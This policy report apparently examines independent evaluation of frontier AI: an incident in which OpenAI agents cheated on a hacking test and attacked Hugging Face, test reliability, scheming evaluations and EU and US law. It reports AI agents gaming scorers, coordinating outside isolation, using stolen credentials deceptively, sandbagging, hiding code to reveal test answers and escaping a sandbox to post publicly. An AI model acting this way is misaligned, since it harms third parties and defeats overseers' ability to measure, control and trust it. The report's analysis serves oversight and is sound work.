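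That July, OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Many of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted method, so agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 that should have been isolated from one another found a message board that other agents had improvised inside a software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked.

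OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period under study as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that the period formally began on 26 June, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. All seven questions in scope were about the agents, and none was about why OpenAI had failed to stop them. Even completely honest answers could therefore leave the public knowing little about the company's conduct.

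Having more data also changed what they understood. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI supplied a fuller set for the third visit, which brought the total to about 1,300. Until then they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They now learned that it was a name, usually for the agent that had coordinated much of the work. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, they might have published a mistaken account of how the agents organised themselves.

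The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming, but could not run the unreleased research model behind roughly 95% of the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's own proposals for investigating such incidents, under which investigators could run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases. Without this access, investigators can describe what agents did but will struggle to establish why.

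The transcripts were so long that the investigators handed much of the reading to AI agents, which OpenAI supplied. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They made mistakes that the team took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analysis failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. The investigators took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR could easily have paid that sum from its donations, but it could not have bought the unusually high usage limits, which OpenAI raised tenfold over the three visits.

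OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms of the work. It let the investigators publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how the research model had been trained and used, which might help explain why the model behaved as it did. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the gaps they marked. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

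The result was still very unflattering to OpenAI, and the public could read it within seven weeks of the attack, so an evaluator working by invitation can do valuable work. OpenAI had the most influence over what the investigators studied and how gently they described it, and a count of redactions would not reveal either.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* sets out the competing accounts.

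Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that the company gave no details of what he had said or when. According to Wang, OpenAI said it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously had access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

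In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes from The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. METR declined to comment.

Balesni and Korbak say the reason OpenAI gave them was contact with outside evaluators, and OpenAI's account does not rule out that this contact was part of the problem. The two sides disagree about whether the contact broke a clear rule and whether that rule was the real reason. Wang's case is different because, by her own account, the stated reason concerned an inbox.

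OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. It has not explained whether METR was already entitled to see the material under its own agreement, or what else the company found. It is also not known whether OpenAI has treated other employees the same way for similar conduct. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to say little about former staff. He reported that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but that record is weak evidence about what these three people did.

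In a letter, the researchers asked OpenAI's leaders to keep the company's commitment to embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and support open discussion between safety staff and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations.

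Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI signed up in November. Even so, Korbak saw the November terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised them.

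The dismissals may have made employees more cautious even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Staff know that two colleagues who worked with evaluators lost their jobs, but they have little public information about which conversations were unacceptable. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a post by Balesni saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. This is one side's account of what unnamed people feel, but an evaluator who relies on candid interviews has reason to worry about it. Apollo's approved list could help or hurt, because employees on it know they have permission to talk, while everyone else has a new reason to keep quiet.

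### Testing the remedies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreeing on access rights, security, independence and legal protections before an assessment begins. The developer would also have to give evaluators any further information they asked for, unless it had a specific reason to refuse and told them what it was. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and the developer would publish a plan for responding to recommendations.

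The default in favour of disclosure is the most important part. OpenAI also fixed its November terms in advance, and they are narrow. In the Hugging Face investigation, nobody could have listed the necessary transcripts at the start, because the investigators learned what was missing only by working with what they had. OpenAI gave them more when they asked, but it was free to refuse. Their third visit would have depended less on OpenAI's goodwill if they had had a right to request more and to be given a reason for each refusal.

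Terms agreed in advance do little to secure an evaluator's renewal. Apollo may be secure for four months, but nothing in its published terms obliges OpenAI to invite it back. A developer that dislikes a report can wait for the contract to end and choose another evaluator without breaking any promise. Continuous assessment, which the paper prefers, makes this harder to do quietly because ending a standing arrangement is visible. A legal right of access would be stronger protection if it were specific. Charnock and colleagues observe that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, which leaves developers and evaluators to negotiate much as they do now.

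*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period so that they did not grow too close to one company. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest developers.

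This would solve the problem with Accenture, because Anthropic would neither choose nor pay its evaluator, although the fund would also need a rule against other business ties. It would help METR less, since METR already has independent money and mainly needs access. The fund would work only if developers agreed in advance to admit whichever assessor it sent. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, which could let the industry influence the fund's rules. Rotation has a drawback too, because each new evaluator would have to learn a company's systems from the beginning, and METR's staff needed three visits to understand one incident. With so few qualified evaluators, it might be better to have two working at the same company on staggered terms.

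Protection for employees is the least developed of these ideas. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found in December 2025 that OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy offered few specific guarantees. Most staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and they could then lose lucrative future payouts. Reports go through the legal team, which would also defend the company. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate, but that would protect the assessors more than the employees who talk to them.

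A written rule that staff may give evaluators anything within the scope of an assessment would have made Korbak's case much easier to judge. It would not have settled Wang's case, and it should not protect someone who passes on unrelated secrets. For disputed cases, OpenAI could let a reviewer accepted by both sides examine the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion. That would respect the company's reasons for keeping the details private and give its remaining safety staff better grounds for deciding whether they can talk to METR.

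## How reliable a finding must be to justify stopping a release

An evaluator with good access and freedom to publish can still be wrong. A test can raise a false alarm or pass a dangerous model, and either mistake is more serious once the finding can stop a release.

### Why a test can be wrong

Evaluators can miss a dangerous capability if they test an AI agent with a weak harness, the software that gives the agent tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a failure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the relevant parts. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underrated the model. Low success rates can also mislead, because a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts may still be useful to a criminal if attempts are cheap. OpenAI recommends reporting the cost per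 success, and calling a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the testing budget runs out.

Faults in the test can raise or lower a score. A model scores too high if the answers were in its training data or it can find them online. It scores too low if a necessary file is missing, if the scorer requires something that isn't in the instructions, or if the model refuses a task it could have done.

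A model might also do badly on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice. One team built five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three that hid nothing. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it found the one it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

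Retraining on a single worked answer to a test question was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An evaluator who can retrain a model may therefore measure a dangerous ability accurately without learning whether the model tried to conceal it. That measurement is often enough for a decision about misuse. However, the models in this experiment were made to sandbag, and a model that developed the habit by itself could be easier or harder to catch.

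### Models that recognise the test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual fear is the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

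The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials, presumably because they took a genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately, but a regulator relying on that test would probably have been too harsh.

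Other results point the opposite way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

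Sometimes the evaluator can tell that a model recognised the test but not whether this affected the result. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that if it scored highly, it might lose some of its abilities or not be released. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly. But its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs. The model may have had no inclination to underperform deliberately, or it may have answered correctly because it saw what Apollo was looking for.

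Evaluators have no standard way to correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that different measures of awareness were mostly unrelated, so a single awareness score would not be enough to make the correction.

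Results may also fail to carry over to real use simply because the test was too short. The long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in 2026 had been told to post some results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted them on GitHub, a public site. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, so OpenAI had not designed its tests for that much persistence.

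### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the clearest case of cheating making a measurement unusable. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model would complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. Software and human reviewers then check the runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

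METR had good access by the standards of outside testing. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. But METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

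The estimate then depended on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

A run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underrate the model and counting it as a success may overrate it. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR (2026) lists only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among the suite's 228, and treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

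METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest would have put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a law had stopped every model with a time horizon above 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under the other two, even though all three methods used the same runs.

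METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is reasonable for an adviser, but an evaluator with a veto would have been clearing the model partly on the developer's own evidence, after its main test had failed.

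METR was even somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. It thought traditional pre-release tests could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

Newer models cheat less on some tests, but the rates vary widely between benchmarks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported that the security company Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gave Opus 5.5's rate as 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The model's rate was about 30% on the benchmark that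 peralice uses. These benchmarks tempt models in different ways, so the figures do not contradict one another. But under a legal limit of 10%, whether Opus 5.5 could be released would depend on which benchmark the law named.

### The dispute over tests for scheming

Tests for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, raise a further problem because researchers disagree about what a positive result means. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025) compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Enthusiastic trainers had collected striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The field collapsed after one of them, Herbert Terrace, recorded every session with his chimpanzee and counted the signs.

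Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticized research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, using weak theory, and exaggerating its interpretations. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing. A study of cheating at chess counted some moves as hacks when they were only unexpected. In a study of sandbagging, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so obedience could explain the result.

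They also objected to scenarios that give a model two conflicting instructions in a menacing story. A model that wavers between finishing its task and allowing its own shutdown is doing much the same thing as one that wavers between recommending two desserts, although the first sounds dangerous. Part of this criticism applies to Apollo's advice against deploying the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot, since most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal at any cost.

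Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* includes the researchers' replies. Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's blackmail study, said his team had wanted a shocking demonstration, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had stated prominently that the study was a stress test and did not represent normal use. Ryan Greenblatt felt that the criticism lumped his team in with others. The institute had praised the control condition in his study. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading suggested, and that a fast-moving field would still need some quick, less rigorous work.

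The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. If a developer says its model never blackmails anyone, one clear example disproves that, even without a control group. But an evaluator who wants to stop a release because the model tends to blackmail people has to show how often it does so, in what circumstances, and whether the instructions caused it.

Test design has moved in that direction. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the model was helping to change itself, and whether it worked alone, to see the effect of each. They also based the test environment on a real coding tool. When they asked models to tell simulated routine work from real work, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.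 The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did.

An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. Souly and colleagues reported no sabotage, but warned that a model might commit it only when confident of escaping notice. *SchemeArena* (2026) addresses another of the institute's criticisms by measuring whether a model schemes unprompted separately from whether it can scheme with guidance. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use also supplies a baseline that earlier studies lacked.

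### When a doubtful finding is enough

None of this work gives error rates that a legislator could rely on. Taylor and colleagues say their sample was too small to estimate error rates. A hypothetical example can still show how accurate a finding must be to support a decision.

Suppose that 5 of 100 models are unacceptable, meaning that a fully informed person would not release them. A test flags 80% of the unacceptable models and 10% of the rest. On average, it flags 4 of the 5 unacceptable models and 9.5 of the 95 acceptable ones, so only about 30% of the flagged models are unacceptable. It also misses an average of one unacceptable model.

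Whether to stop a flagged model depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model is unacceptable, C the cost of wrongly stopping it and L the loss from wrongly releasing it. Stopping the model is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Releasing it has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

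p > C / (C + L)

In the example, p is 4/13.5 for a flagged model, so stopping its release is justified if L is more than about 2.4 (9.5/4) times C. A flag that is wrong seven times in ten can therefore justify stopping a release if the possible harm is a few times greater than the cost of the delay or lost product.

The answer depends heavily on how common unacceptable models are, which nobody knows. If only 1 model in 100 were unacceptable, the same flag would mean about a 7% chance that the model is unacceptable, and L would have to exceed 12 times C to justify stopping the release. If 20 in 100 were unacceptable, the chance would be 67%, and stopping would be justified even if L were slightly more than half of C.

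Summerfield and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the stakes are so high. The rule is compatible with their position, because a larger L lowers the probability at which it makes sense to act but does not make the harm more probable. An evaluator whose evidence supports 30% should report 30%, however severe the harm would be. Setting C and L is a separate job, and there is a good case for giving it to someone who answers to the public, since the developer would bear only part of L.

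A second test can make a finding much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will flag, on average, 3.2 of the 4 unacceptable models and 0.95 of the 9.5 acceptable ones. The probability that a model flagged twice is unacceptable is then 3.2/4.15, or about 77%.

Independence is hard to achieve because evaluators often share methods and assumptions. In the sandbagging experiment, the builders gave some honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which misled both the people reading transcripts and the probes of the models' internal activity. If the second test in the example repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the probability that a model flagged by both is dangerous would be only 40%. Tests that share weaknesses are also more likely to miss the same dangerous model. A second evaluator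 therefore adds much more by using a different method than by rerunning the first evaluator's tasks.

### A hold and a retest

An evaluator, or a regulator acting on its finding, could have the power to hold a release temporarily instead of forbidding it. With the same invented figures and an independent second test, the results for 100 models would be:

| Rule | Acceptable models stopped for good | Unacceptable models released | Models delayed, then released |
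|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that the developer always ignores | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Permanent veto after one flag | 9.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Hold after one flag, permanent stop after a second | 0.95 | 1.8 | 9.35 |

Compared with the veto, the hold lets through about 8.6 more acceptable models and 0.8 more unacceptable ones. Ignoring the effects of delay, the hold is the better rule unless L is more than about 10.7 times C. L could easily be that large for some of the harms evaluators look for, such as an engineered pandemic. For those harms, one clean retest should not be enough to lift a hold, and the developer should have to change the model or produce stronger evidence.

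The table also leaves out the main practical advantage of a hold, which is that developers can repair models. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a release decision. OpenAI went through such a cycle with its long-running model. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But OpenAI ran and graded this retest itself, and a binding hold would need an outsider to do both.

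Retests after a repair can mislead, because a developer that trains a model until it passes a known test may teach it only to pass that test. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training could teach models to evade their monitors. A retest should therefore include tasks the developer has not seen, and the hold on release should be long enough to run it. METR's measurements take at least one to two weeks and the AEF-1 standard suggests 20 business days, so about a month would often be enough. Some legislators have proposed statutory waiting periods. The hold should also have a fixed end and a stated standard for lifting it, because an evaluator who could keep renewing it would in effect have a veto.

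Developers can fairly argue that current tests are too error-prone for one result to justify a permanent veto. According to Transformer, Apollo wrote in January 2024 that trustworthy evaluations matter especially if a company might go to court over a decision not to deploy. In court, an evaluator defending a veto of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to justify relying on the 71-hour figure rather than the 11-hour one.

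The same error is an equally good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety. In the example, about 1.2% of the models that pass are unacceptable, and that figure assumes somebody has measured the test's accuracy. Supporters of binding evaluation can reasonably ask for a release to be held because of a doubtful warning. A developer that dismisses the warning because the science is immature cannot then cite a pass from the same science as proof that its model is safe.

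## Laws and bills that attach consequences to a finding

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union lets an outside evaluator stop a release. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but it decides for itself whether a finding justifies that. American state laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to publish information and report incidents. Several bills would go further, but Congress has passed none of them.

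### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to evaluate new models of this kind, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require outside evaluation.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can sign the Code to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, or show it some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

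The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is no riskier, for the danger in question, than a reference model that already counts as safe. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

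The developer picks the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also sends the office any outside evaluators' reports along with its own report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Under the Code, a signatory may not proceed if it concludes, using criteria it wrote, that a risk is unacceptable. An adverse finding can therefore stop a release, but only if it leads the developer to that conclusion.

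The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the Act gives ordinary evaluators no equivalent right.

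### State laws in the US

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to hire any. A developer that receives a bad finding may release the model anyway. It breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about the risk, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

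In September 2026 California added two laws on AI evaluators, described in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations, private bodies that judge whether an AI system meets safety criteria. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to use these organizations. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

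New York's RAISE Act has been enacted and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. One remaining difference is the deadline for reporting a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

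Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo annual audits on catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies verified under the pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives them a reason to seek a favourable finding from their verifier.

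The table leaves out the Illinois audits and the Connecticut pilot.

| Rule and status | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator judges | Who receives the finding | What must follow if it is adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations (since August 2026) | The Commission | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risk | The Commission | Nothing automatic; the Commission may require repairs or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
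| EU Code of Practice (voluntary way to comply with the Act) | The developer | The model's systemic risks | The developer, then the AI Office | The developer must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer asks, within its framework | The developer; the public gets a summary | The developer must not publish false statements about the risk |
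| California SB 813 (enacted; designations due by 2028) | Whoever commissions the work | Safety and risk of a model or system | No required recipient | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, if it uses one | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |

### Voluntary review in the US and UK

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary federal review framework. Under it, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said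 the order's voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

The framework is also confidential, so outsiders cannot check what standard the reviewers apply or what they do about a bad result. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups asked Trump to publish it. They argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could favour those companies and enable regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry gains control of its regulator.

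The White House accord of September 2026, which is also voluntary, says nothing about what should happen after an adverse finding.

The British and American government institutes also test models by agreement. OpenAI broke no rule when it released GPT-5.5 before the UK institute could check the model's repaired safeguards. In June 2026, the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still lacked formal authorisation from Congress. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* described a plan that month to authorise the institute and give it $100 million a year for three years.

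### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with other members on 23 July 2026. It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties as a company grows.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
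|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; register with the government; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment |

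The government could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a company learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the bill might not cover that model.

The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The verification organization, or verifier, judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate and must report at least every six months. Its assessment also covers models that only the developer's staff use. The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, so the law would guarantee much of the access that evaluators now negotiate by contract.

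Safeguards are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Verifiers must therefore estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers. Specialists in hacking or pathogens have no particular skill at estimating benefits, and people with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions because they value the benefits differently.

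A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would submit their methods and show that they were independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it abandoned its plan, lost its independence or failed to keep up with the technology. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

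The bill would make these organisations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This might persuade more organisations to take on the work, but it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for doing it carelessly.

The bill's future is uncertain. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the revision would let stricter state laws survive, and that its full text was not yet out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the revision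 would require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member of the next Congress would have to reintroduce it.

### One adverse finding under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model in ten days. Its verifier finds that a skilled attacker can get past the model's hacking safeguards within hours, and concludes that its last favourable report no longer holds.

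The July text gives the verifier seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer then has seven days to describe its planned response, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that response is enough. The developer must send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. If everyone uses the full time, the report arrives on day 7, the developer releases the model on day 10, and its written response is due on day 14. The Under Secretary receives the complete file on day 28, which is 18 days after the release.

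The developer could also refuse the recommended repair. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for not replying, for denying access or for misleading the Under Secretary, but it does not list rejecting a recommendation as a violation. One clause requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it appears among the rules for verifiers and may apply only to them. The government would have a stronger case if the developer had promised in its own framework not to release a model with such a weakness. Releasing the model would then violate the bill's duty to follow the framework, and the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

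Developers must publish a redacted version of each regular assessment within 30 days, but the bill does not require them to publish supplemental reports, so the public might hear nothing about those for months. State attorneys general could choose to receive the supplemental reports.

If the verifier thought the weakness posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

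The Secretary would have to work quickly, because a final order is possible only while a provisional one is in effect. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, five days before the provisional order lapses. If the Secretary missed that deadline, a final order would require new evidence, because the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

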